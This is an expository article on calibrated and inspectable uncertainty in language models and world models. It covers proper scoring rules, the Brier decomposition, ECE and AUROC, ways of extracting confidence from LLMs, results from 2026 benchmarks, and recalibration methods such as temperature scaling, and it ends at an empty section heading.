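# Calibrated and Inspectable Uncertainty in Language Models and World Models, and How to Verify It

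## What calibrated and inspectable uncertainty mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems often express uncertainty as a probability, such as a 70% chance that an answer is correct or that a robot's next push will topple a stack of blocks. A system's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often things happen, so that about 70% of the claims it rates at 70% turn out true. They are inspectable if a person or an independent program can see how each number was produced, question the steps and redo the calculation. Meteorologists developed much of the mathematics of calibration that machine learning now uses, beginning with Glenn Brier's 1950 paper on scoring weather forecasts. Inspection is a concern largely because neural networks compute their outputs from billions of learned numbers, called weights, that nobody can read as a series of reasoning steps.

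*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two language models that each get 90% of questions right. If one reports low confidence on the questions it gets wrong, its users know which answers to check, whereas the other reports the same confidence whether it is right or wrong. Developers seldom publish the calibration results that would show this difference. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, although OpenAI had reported some for GPT-4.

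### Where the probabilities come from

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software picks a token, usually by drawing at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x is the product of the steps:

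P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A two-token reply whose tokens had probabilities 0.8 and 0.5 therefore has probability 0.4.

The weights behind these numbers come from two rounds of training. In pre-training, the developer adjusts them so that the model puts more probability on the token that actually comes next in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which does little except continue text. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers show it example conversations (fine-tuning) and reward it for replies that people or automatic checks rate well (reinforcement learning). *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) explains that the reinforcement learning starts from the base model and keeps the new model close to it. Calibration can still suffer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran,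 Bradley and colleagues, 2025) cites strong evidence that base models are calibrated about the next token, and finds that post-training with reinforcement learning breaks a related kind of calibration, which concerns the meaning of an answer.

A token probability is the probability of a wording, so the probability of an answer must be added up across the wordings that express it. For example, a model asked for the capital of France might reply "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.3 and "The capital of France is Paris" with probability 0.15. The model then puts 95% on Paris, though no single reply has that probability. A model can also write a confidence into its answer ("I am 80% sure"), but it generates that number the way it generates any other text. The probabilities a model describes can differ a good deal from the ones it samples from. *Instruction-Tuned Language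 Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that in one openly documented model family, OLMo-2, the distance between a requested distribution and the model's actual samples grew at every post-training stage, rising from 0.236 to 0.442 overall, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap.

AI researchers have no consensus on what a "world model" is, according to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026). The paper traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the world in their minds and use them to try out actions before taking them. The term is commonly used in two senses. One is a learned simulator, a neural network that predicts what happens next from the current situation and an action. The other is an explicit model of causes, which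 names its variables and states how each depends on the others.

Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, use the example of a robot at a table with a red block and a blue block. A learned simulator can predict the next camera image from the current one and a proposed push without representing the fact that the red block is leaning on the blue one. An explicit model can have a variable for that fact and a stated rule for how a push changes it. Kori and Russo also warn that a simulator trained on recordings predicts what tends to follow an action, which equals the action's effect only if nothing unrecorded influenced both the action and what followed. If a human operator pushed only blocks that felt firmly placed, and the camera could not record that feeling, the simulator will learn that pushing is safe.

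### Calibration and sharpness

Let Y be 1 if an event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster is calibrated if, for every probability p that it states,

P(Y = 1 | stated p) = p.

Calibration is a property of a whole collection of forecasts, and it is a weaker requirement than it sounds. Rain on one day with a 10% forecast does not show that the forecasts are miscalibrated, but rain on half of several hundred such days does.

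Two forecasters work in a town where it rains on 30% of days. Forecaster A gives a 30% chance of rain every day. Forecaster B checks a barometer, then gives a 10% chance on two thirds of days and 70% on the rest. It rains on 10% of the first group of days and 70% of the second, which matches the overall rate of 30% (2/3 × 0.1 + 1/3 × 0.7 = 0.3). Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but only B's forecasts help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

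Unlike A's forecasts, B's are sharp, meaning that their probabilities move away from the base rate, here 30%, toward 0 or 1. But a forecaster can easily become sharper without knowing anything more. Forecaster C reads the same barometer as B but says 0% where B says 10% and 100% where B says 70%.

### Scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. The Brier score averages the squared error over N forecasts:

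Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The logarithmic score, or log score, charges the forecaster according to how little probability went to what actually happened:

Log = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

Lower is better for both. Both are also strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster minimises its expected penalty by stating the probability it believes, and only by doing so. Brier was after a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not play, according to the history in Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. For his score the proof takes one line. If a forecaster believes that rain has probability q but states p, the expected penalty is

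q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero when p = q. Many sensible-looking penalties are not minimized at p = q. Under the absolute error |p − y|, for example, the expected penalty is q + p(1 − 2q). With q = 0.7, this falls as p rises, so a forecaster who believes 70% does best by reporting 100%.

Pre-training a language model minimises the log score of its next-token forecasts, which makes good token-level calibration in base models less surprising.

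In the rainy town, A's Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, B's is 2/3 × 0.09 + 1/3 × 0.21 = 0.13, and C's is 0.167. The log score (with natural logarithms) is 0.61 for A and 0.42 for B. It is infinite for C, because sooner or later C gives rain a probability of zero on a day when it rains. B is best under both rules, but C beats A only under the Brier score. Waghmare and Ziegel warn that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data, although every proper rule gives the ideal forecaster the best expected score. Whoever chooses the rule therefore has to decide how heavily to penalise false certainty in the application at hand.

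### Splitting the Brier score

A single score mixes up how honest the numbers are with how much they tell. The meteorologist Allan Murphy separated the two in 1973. Sort the days by the forecast they received. If group i holds a share wᵢ of the days, with stated probability pᵢ and observed rain frequency oᵢ, and b is the base rate, then

Brier = b(1 − b) − Σ wᵢ(oᵢ − b)² + Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − oᵢ)²

or, in words, uncertainty minus resolution plus calibration error. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, showed that strictly proper scores split this way in general, including for events with more than two outcomes.

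The uncertainty term depends only on how often it rains. Here it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for every forecaster, which is also the score of A, who always states the base rate. People often call this term irreducible, which is a little misleading, because a good forecaster can offset it with resolution even though no forecaster can change it. Someone who always predicted rain or no rain with certainty, and was always right, would have a resolution of 0.21 and a score of zero.

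Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones. A's resolution is zero. B's is 2/3 × (0.1 − 0.3)² + 1/3 × (0.7 − 0.3)² = 0.08, which accounts for the whole difference between A's Brier score of 0.21 and B's of 0.13. C sorts the days into the same two groups as B, so it has the same resolution, but it has a calibration error of 2/3 × 0.1² + 1/3 × 0.3² = 0.037. By the rule of thumb in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), a forecast is useful if its resolution exceeds its calibration error, so C is still useful. Some writers use "resolution" and "sharpness" interchangeably. This does little harm when forecasters are calibrated, but C is sharper than B and has the same resolution.

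### Reliability diagrams, ECE and AUROC

A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against stated probability. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal, and points below it mean that the forecasts were too high. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) presents diagrams for 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger. The forecasts came from the European weather centre's ensemble, one of the world's best forecasting systems, which runs 52 parallel simulations and counts how many produce rain. When the ensemble gave a 17% to 38% chance of rain, it rained 12.5% of the time. When it gave a 40% to 81% chance, it rained 48% of the time. The ensemble overestimated the chance of rain, at least in that town in that season.

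Expected calibration error (ECE) compresses such a diagram into one number. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin m by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

ECE can change with the choice of bins. A deeper problem is that Forecaster A has an ECE of zero. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that anyone can push ECE toward zero by giving the overall accuracy as their confidence every time.

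AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) has the opposite blind spot. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(confidence on a correct answer > confidence on a wrong answer) + ½ P(tie)

For weather, read "rainy day" and "dry day". Only the order of the forecasts matters, so C's exaggeration costs nothing.

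| Forecaster | States | Brier | Calibration error | Resolution | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% always | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 10% or 70% | 0.13 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.82 |
| C | 0% or 100% | 0.167 | 0.037 | 0.08 | 0.167 | 0.82 |

Judging a method by calibration error alone can mislead researchers too. In *Calibration in Context*, Resin (2026) re-examined a 2022 result by Gupta and Ramdas, who had compared methods for recalibrating image classifiers only by their calibration error. Their winning method sorts predictions into bins, replaces each prediction with the observed frequency in its bin, and skips the usual step of making the class probabilities sum to one. Resin averaged the results over seven models on CIFAR-100, a collection of pictures in 100 classes. With Brier scores multiplied by 100, calibration error fell from 0.039 to 0.003, but the full score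 worsened from 0.327 to 0.865. Accuracy dropped from 77.5% to 48.3%. The method had removed most of the models' ability to tell the classes apart. Even the gain in calibration held only when each class was assessed separately. Under a stricter definition that considers all the class probabilities together, the method had a large calibration error.

### Chance and ignorance

A 50% forecast can reflect either chance or ignorance. Before a coin toss, the outcome is open. Once the coin has landed under someone's hand, the outcome is settled, but onlookers don't know it. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. More information reduces only epistemic uncertainty. For language models, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also count ambiguity in the question as aleatoric. They recommend that a model abstain when the question is ambiguous, and look things up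 or train further when its uncertainty is epistemic.

Calibration metrics cannot distinguish ignorance from chance. At least 0.08 of A's 0.21 was ignorance, because a barometer removed it. The remaining 0.13 might be chance, or it might be ignorance of something a satellite picture would show, and no score computed from B's forecasts can determine which.

A person can have all the information needed to work out a mathematical fact and still be uncertain about it because they haven't done the computation. The millionth decimal digit of π is fixed, and anyone who knows the definition of π can calculate it given enough time. But someone who hasn't done so and must bet on whether the digit is a 7 should give a probability of about 10%, which will be well calibrated over many such digits. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) makes the same point about language models. Once a model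 has given its answer, that answer is right or wrong and the objective probability is 1 or 0, but a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain.

This kind of uncertainty conflicts with coherence, which means obeying the rules of probability. Those rules require assigning probability 1 to anything that follows logically from what one already accepts, so putting 60% on a conjecture that has an undiscovered proof breaks them. Only a reasoner with unlimited computation could always avoid this. A reasoner with limited computation can still be calibrated, so that about 60% of the conjectures it rates at 60% turn out to be true. It can also improve its estimates without learning new facts. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that could write a proof sketch before estimating the probability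 that a conjecture is true, and argues that a good sketch may justify more confidence than the network's immediate guess. The system could then give its user both the sketch and the estimate.

### Three separate questions

Inspection consists of reading, questioning and recomputing, and a proof sketch allows the reading. Systems often allow only one of the three. For example, anyone who downloads an open-weight network can recompute its outputs, but reading the weights doesn't explain those outputs. A chatbot's stated reasons are easy to read but usually contain nothing to recompute.

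An explicit probability model can allow all of it. Suppose that the barometer in the rainy town falls on 7 of every 9 rainy days and on 1 of every 7 dry ones. Start from the prior probability of 30%. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of rain once the barometer has fallen:

(0.3 × 7/9) / (0.3 × 7/9 + 0.7 × 1/7) = 0.7

The same calculation for a steady barometer gives 10%. These two results are B's forecasts. A sceptic who disputes the 7 in 9 can now substitute another figure and see how the 70% changes.

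Three questions about any such number must be answered separately: is it right on average, can people read the reasons for it, and did those reasons produce it?

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, imagines a program that multiplies integers by looking up the answers in a vast table of unknown origin. It passes every test, but there is no theory of how it works to inspect, only the table. Worden concludes that 120 successful tests show only that the program handles those 120 cases correctly. But if the tester drew the cases at random from those the program will meet in use, 120 successes also show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 2.5%. Worden is right that the table offers no assurance about any particular untested product, or about new kinds of input. The same is true of a neural network that turns raw pressure readings into B's forecasts, since its numbers are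 right on average but we can't inspect how it reaches them.

Suppose somebody copies B's explicit model but leaves in the prior from a wetter town, where it rains on 60% of days. The model will give 89% where it should give 70%, and 28% where it should give 10%. The numbers are wrong, but a reader has a chance of finding the mistake because every step is written out and those steps did produce the numbers.

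A less visible failure arises when a network forecasts from satellite images and matches B's numbers exactly, but a second program explains the forecast with a paragraph about the falling barometer. The paragraph is clear and even good meteorology, but it played no part in the forecast. If the satellite feed breaks, a reader who trusts the paragraph will check the barometer, find it working, and be wrongly reassured. If the network were also badly calibrated, the system would pass only on readability. A system can also pass only on the third question. For example, a network could write itself notes in a shorthand that nobody can decode, depend on them completely, and forecast badly.

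Researchers who study explanations make a similar distinction. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, roughly whether it convinces people, from its faithfulness, whether it reflects what the model did. A record of outcomes can't reveal an unfaithful explanation, since the satellite network's record is as good as B's. To detect one, somebody has to change the input given as the reason, for instance by feeding in a false barometer reading, and see whether the forecast changes.

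## Getting a probability out of a language model

At least five different numbers can describe how sure a language model is, and they measure different things. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the model replies "Canberra".

| Method | Access needed | Extra cost | What the number refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | Token probabilities | None | The chance that the model writes exactly these words |
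| P(True) | Token probabilities, or many repeated verdicts | One short extra call, or many | The chance that the model writes "True" when it checks "Canberra" |
| Agreement among samples | Text only | Several full replies, often ten, and a way to match meanings | The chance that a fresh reply would also mean Canberra |
| Semantic entropy | Text only | The same as for agreement | The spread of meanings among replies to this question |
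| Verbalized confidence | Text only | A few tokens, plus a second model if the answer uses words instead of numbers | Whatever event the prompt names |

The first four describe the model's behaviour, not the probability that Canberra is the capital. They may track that probability well or badly, and testing them on questions with known answers shows which. A stated confidence needs the same test. Kadavath and colleagues described P(True) in 2022, Lin and colleagues trained a model to put its uncertainty into words the same year, and Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023. Researchers who have access to a model's weights can also read confidence from its internal activations.

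### A wording is not a claim

Different wordings of an answer share its probability, and length lowers the probability of each wording even more. A reply of 1,000 tokens, each with probability 0.99, has a total probability of about 0.00004, whether or not it is true.

Researchers therefore often average the token probabilities. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses the geometric mean, and *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the ordinary mean. Suppose a model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney", giving each of the first five words a probability of 0.99 and "Sydney" a probability of 0.3. The whole sentence has probability 0.29, close to the probability of "Sydney", the word that determines whether the answer is right. The geometric mean is 0.81 and the ordinary mean is 0.88, because the five easy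 words raise the average. These averages can be useful scores, but they aren't probabilities of any event.

P(True) avoids the wording problem by turning the claim into a one-token question. The user shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is (A) true or (B) false, and reads the probability of "A". If the provider hides token probabilities, the user can ask many times and use the fraction of "A" answers instead. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, tested both versions on the open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B. On questions with one correct answer, the average scores were almost identical, 79.2% and 79.3%, but the model was right only 48% of the time. The token probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than the fraction did, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.68.

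### Agreement and semantic entropy

To measure agreement, the user asks the model the same question ten times, groups the replies by meaning and takes the share of the largest group. If seven replies mean Canberra, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne, agreement is 0.7. Someone or something has to judge which replies mean the same thing. For factual questions, Nakkiran and colleagues had a second language model reduce each reply to a short standard answer.

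Semantic entropy takes account of the other replies too. If group k holds a share pₖ of the samples, then

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Canberra contributes 0.7 × 0.357 = 0.250, Sydney 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.322 and Melbourne 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.230. The total entropy is 0.80, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. For ten replies, entropy ranges from 0 when all have the same meaning to 2.30 when all have different meanings. If the three dissenting replies had all meant Sydney, agreement would still be 0.7 but the entropy would fall to 0.61.

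An entropy of 0.80 nats has to be converted into a probability, and how well calibrated that probability is depends heavily on the conversion. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) first rescaled GPT-4o's semantic entropies to between 0 and 1, which gave an average ECE of 0.67 over three sets of questions. When they fitted the conversion to questions with known answers, the ECE fell to 0.05. The entropy is also computed for the question as a whole rather than for each reply, so a user who received the Melbourne reply would see the same 0.80.

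Ten samples give only a rough estimate. If the model's true share for Canberra is 0.7, the share in ten samples has a standard error of 0.14. Fifty samples, the number Nakkiran and colleagues used, reduce the standard error to 0.06 but take five times as much computation. The share also depends on the temperature setting, which controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, all ten replies will usually be the same, so their agreement doesn't measure the model's confidence.

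Agreement overstates a model's accuracy when the model makes the same mistake every time, but understates it when a question has more than one right answer. Wang, Ni and colleagues wrote 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six correct answers, such as naming someone who won a certain award between two given years. As the number of correct answers rose from one to six, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B rose from 48.0% to 61.7%, while its average agreement fell from 51.3% to 35.9% because it spread its replies over several correct answers. The version with 8 billion weights, which produced fewer of the alternative answers, lost only about a third as much agreement.

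On a mixture of all these questions, agreement had an AUROC of 0.75, down from 0.80 on single-answer questions alone. The researchers propose adding up the token probabilities of all the sampled replies, which gave 0.77 on the mixture, a small improvement in ranking only. Agreement measures whether the model would give the same answer again, and refining how the replies are grouped won't make it measure whether that answer is right.

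### Stated confidence in the models of 2026

Many commercial providers withhold token probabilities, and ten samples cost ten times as much as one, so users often just ask the model how sure it is. They can ask about any event, including whether a claim that the model didn't produce is true. The stated probabilities are usually too high. Llama 3.1 70B's stated confidence averaged 94.8% on the single-answer questions, but it got only 48% of them right.

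The frontier models of 2026 do better, though unevenly. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) reports results for 15 models on 200 private four-option questions. Some questions were spatial puzzles or exact calculations. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts that almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a Madrid kiosk on a certain day. A model that guesses blindly and always gives 25% as its confidence gets a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

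The best models and the volunteer have similar Brier scores, but the Brier score also rewards getting the answers right. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time and the volunteer 70.5%. If each had given that overall accuracy as their confidence on every question, they would have scored 0.143 and 0.208. The volunteer's sense of which answers to trust therefore lowered the score by 0.103, while Gemini's lowered it by only 0.040. One volunteer is weak evidence about people in general, but the comparison gives little reason to think that the models have caught up on this skill.

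Other figures from the same year vary with the task. *Clean Scores* tested models as question-answering agents in September:

- *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all its answers at 90% or above. In the plain version of the task there were 123 such answers, with an average stated confidence of 98.5%, and 82.9% of them were right. Claude Fable 5 spread its answers over more confidence levels.
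- *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), from May, gives an ECE of 0.12 for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 on filling gaps in proofs. At the highest confidence level, though, GPT-5.2's error was only 0.008 and Gemini's was 0.12, so a user could rely on near-certainty from one and not from the other.

The largest calibration errors come from the hardest questions. On the leaderboard of Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, the top entry after the September 2026 update was right 54.8% of the time, with a calibration error of 39 percentage points. The second was right 46.5% of the time, with an error of 20 points. This measure squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so it runs higher than ECE. The organisers accepted only questions that several frontier models had got wrong.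 This selection makes those models, and others that share their mistakes, look more overconfident than they are in ordinary use.

### What "very likely" means

Tao and colleagues compared token probability, stated numbers and hedging words as measures of confidence in 80 models with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters. The models took a multiple-choice test covering subjects from physics to law, and a second model scored how uncertain the wording of each reply sounded. On average across the models, these hedging scores performed roughly 10% better than the next-best method on both ECE and AUROC.

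I would expect some of that advantage to come from the judge.

Small models often ignored the instruction to hedge. The judge tended to mark these replies as highly uncertain, and many of them were wrong, so the score was partly detecting failures to follow the instruction. Tao and colleagues checked the judge only in a small experiment.

Readers also need to interpret hedging words correctly. Duan and colleagues collected human ratings for 115 phrases, with an average of 336 per phrase. They then calculated which value for each phrase best predicted whether GPT-4o's answers to a set of science questions were right.

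| Phrase | People's average | Value fitted to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| confident | 0.900 | 0.839 |
| very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |

The values in the right-hand column look like positions on a coarse scale rather than measured frequencies. Every value is a multiple of 1/31, and if they were frequencies, GPT-4o would have been wrong every time it wrote "likely", which is hard to believe. The column also doesn't show how GPT-4o would reply if asked what "very likely" means. The order of the values is more informative than their sizes. In these answers, "I think" was a better sign of a correct answer than "very likely", though most readers would assume the opposite.

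*Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2025) points out that people also read the same phrase differently, and that "high confidence" may mean anything from 80% to 100%. The paper represents each phrase as a distribution over probabilities, taken from a survey of radiologists. A single figure, such as 0.853 for "very likely", hides this variation.

### Why base models can be calibrated about meanings

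Many base models are calibrated about the meaning of their answers, although they aren't trained to be. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that this is a by-product of pre-training, which minimises the log score. If a model were right only 60% of the time when it put 70% on its top answer, it could lower its log score by moving some probability away from every wording of that answer in those cases. Pre-training should already have found such a simple improvement. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated about its top answers exactly when no adjustment of this kind would help. They assume, with partial theoretical support, that training finds these adjustments.

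The adjustment is easy only if the model can estimate, before it writes anything, how its own answers will be distributed, though it doesn't need to have the right answer. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Canberra" a less likely final answer, it must change the probability of the first token.

This predicts good calibration when a base model answers directly and worse calibration when it has to work the answer out first. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on four sets of questions, using models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, including the smallest. When base models reasoned step by step on maths problems, they became underconfident. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it was often only modestly more common than the others.

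Post-training also undermines the argument, because reinforcement learning and preference training don't minimise the log score. Developers can add a reward for calibration, but the usual methods don't include one. Researchers compared three versions of Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion weights. The base version and the version fine-tuned on example conversations were better calibrated than the third, which had also been trained to prefer some replies over others.

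### Conflicting evidence on post-training

Using average token probabilities, Tan and colleagues also found that post-trained models from three families were more overconfident on trivia questions than their base versions. Tao and colleagues, however, report that post-training improved both ECE and AUROC in the Qwen3 family under all three of their methods, and that turning on reasoning improved both further.

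*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain the disagreement with a much larger experiment, which collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 open-weight models on seven sets of questions, mostly scientific. In most families, instruction tuning pushed nearly all the probability onto a single answer letter, whether or not it was right. Among reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral also concentrated the probability on one letter, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which weighed several options before answering, kept it spread out. Tao and colleagues compared versions before and after post-training only for Qwen3, so their result may reflect that family more than post-training. Their prompt also required a fixed format, which base models are bad at following.

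Collapse is worse than ordinary overconfidence. If a model gives 90% to answers that are right 70% of the time, someone can later correct the 90% to 70%, but if it gives 99% to every answer, the numbers don't show which answers to doubt.

Müller and colleagues also scored four methods on the same long answers, whose average length ranged from 286 tokens on the easiest set to 2,403 on the hardest. Verbalized scores clustered at a few high values and, in instruction-tuned models, showed no relation to accuracy. P(True) scores were near 1, and the product of the token confidences was near 0 because long replies always have tiny probabilities. Only agreement among ten samples rose and fell with accuracy.

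Müller and colleagues present this as an extension of Nakkiran and colleagues' finding, but the two results are hard to reconcile. Nakkiran and colleagues found good calibration in base models that answered directly, but often poor calibration in post-trained models and in models that reasoned first, which are the kinds Müller and colleagues tested. Part of the difference may come from how Müller and colleagues summarise each method, which is by the correlation between confidence and accuracy. A model whose confidence is 20 points too low throughout would still have a perfect correlation. However, they also report that their calibration plots look well aligned, so the choice of measure is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

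Neither agreement nor the closely related semantic entropy is always the best method. Tan and colleagues compared four standard methods on trivia questions, using post-trained models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The lowest ECE came from average token probability for Llama 3.1 (0.17), P(True) for Qwen2.5 (0.21) and semantic entropy for OLMo 2 (0.19). Anyone choosing a method has to test it on the model and the kind of question they will use.

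### Agents that act over many steps

An agent may search, run code and edit files for dozens of steps before it finishes, and its user mainly wants to know whether the whole run will succeed. Calibrated confidence in each step isn't enough to predict that, because the answer also depends on whether errors occur in the same runs. Suppose an agent gives each of ten steps a 90% chance of being right, and 90% of steps are right. If the errors are independent, only about 35% of runs will be free of mistakes, but if they all fall in the same 10% of runs, 90% will be.

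*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a protocol that checks calibration at several points during a run, since a warning after the last step comes too late to change anything. It reports the results for each stage separately because averaging them can hide errors. For example, an agent might state a 70% chance of success both early and late in its runs, when the true rates are 80% for the early statements and 60% for the late ones. With equal numbers of each, the pooled success rate would be 70%, and the agent would look perfectly calibrated.

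Lin and colleagues tried the protocol on four models in runs of up to 50 steps. Pooling hid overconfidence that appeared only at later stages. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps the agent had taken.

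## Correcting a model's probabilities after training

An operator can correct a model's probabilities without retraining the model. The usual method, recalibration, uses a calibration set of questions with known answers that the model did not see in training. The operator compares the model's confidence on these questions with how often it was right, fits a formula that converts confidence to observed accuracy, and applies it to every later confidence score. Duan and colleagues used this kind of correction to convert semantic entropies into probabilities.

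### Temperature scaling and its relatives

Histogram binning sorts confidences into ranges, called bins, and replaces each confidence with the model's accuracy in that bin. If a model was right 62% of the time when it reported 80% to 90%, every later report in that range becomes 62%. The image-classifier results that Resin re-examined used this method. Isotonic regression also assigns one probability to each range, but it chooses the ranges from the data and never gives a higher confidence a lower probability. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve. It takes the log-odds of the confidence, ln(p/(1 − p)), multiplies them by one fitted number, adds another, and converts the result back into a probability. Temperature scaling only divides the log-odds by a fitted number T, the temperature.

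A confidence of 0.90 has log-odds of ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20. Dividing by a temperature of 2 gives 1.10, which converts back to a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−1.10)) = 0.75. The same temperature changes 0.99 to 0.91 and 0.60 to 0.55, and leaves 0.50 unchanged. A temperature above 1 moves probabilities toward 0.50, and one below 1 moves them away.

With more than two options, the operator raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that this requires only the probabilities, not the network's raw outputs. It traces the idea to the statistician David Cox, who used the same single number in 1958 to test whether a set of probabilities varied too much or too little.

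The operator normally picks the temperature T that gives the lowest log score on the calibration set. If the model got every calibration question right, the best T is as close to zero as possible, which makes the model certain of every answer. That certainty can be unjustified, because a perfect record on a small calibration set may be luck. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1, so that the correction can never make a model more confident.

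Temperature scaling can correct a model's confidences well by fitting only one number, T. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) tested several corrections on a network that sorted pictures into 100 classes. The network's ECE was 16.5% before correction, 5.0% after isotonic regression, 2.7% after histogram binning and 1.3% after temperature scaling. Matrix scaling, an extension of Platt scaling that fits about 10,000 numbers for 100 classes, raised the ECE to 25.5% because it overfitted the calibration set. Temperature scaling is also easy to check, because anyone with the calibration set and the model's confidences can recompute T in a fraction of a second, even if nobody understands how the network works.

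### What rescaling cannot add

Temperature scaling divides every answer's log-odds by the same T, so an answer with a confidence of 0.90 still ranks above one with 0.80, although both numbers change. AUROC depends only on this ranking, so it stays the same. Platt scaling also preserves the ranking if its multiplier is positive, and isotonic regression can tie neighbouring values but not reverse their order. Histogram binning can reverse the order of two groups of answers. None of these methods can separate a right answer from a wrong one that received the same confidence.

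When questions have more than two options, temperature scaling can change which questions the model is most confident about. Suppose a model gives its top answer 0.60 on one question, with three other options sharing the rest equally, and 0.55 on another question with only one other option. A temperature of 2 lowers these to 0.41 and 0.53, so the model is now more confident on the second question. The order of the options within each question never changes, so temperature scaling can't correct a wrong top answer.

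Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, give an extreme example. They recalibrated the stated confidence of a model on four-option medical exam questions, after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers but not calibration. The fitted temperature, about 47.9, narrowed the range of confidences from 0.5–1.0 to 0.50–0.62, so a stated 99% became 52%. This made the confidences less misleading, but no more useful for picking out the answers a doctor should check.

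A well-calibrated signal can still be nearly useless. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested a confidence measure on true and false statements translated into eight languages.

| Language | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.158 | 0.78 | 0.231 |
| Hindi | 0.060 | 0.58 | 0.248 |
| Thai | 0.064 | 0.60 | 0.246 |

The measure has its lowest ECE in Hindi, but its Brier scores there are barely better than the 0.25 that always answering 50% would get. Recalibration could correct much of the error in English but little in Hindi, where calibration error is already low and the operator needs a more informative signal.

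### Errors that cancel

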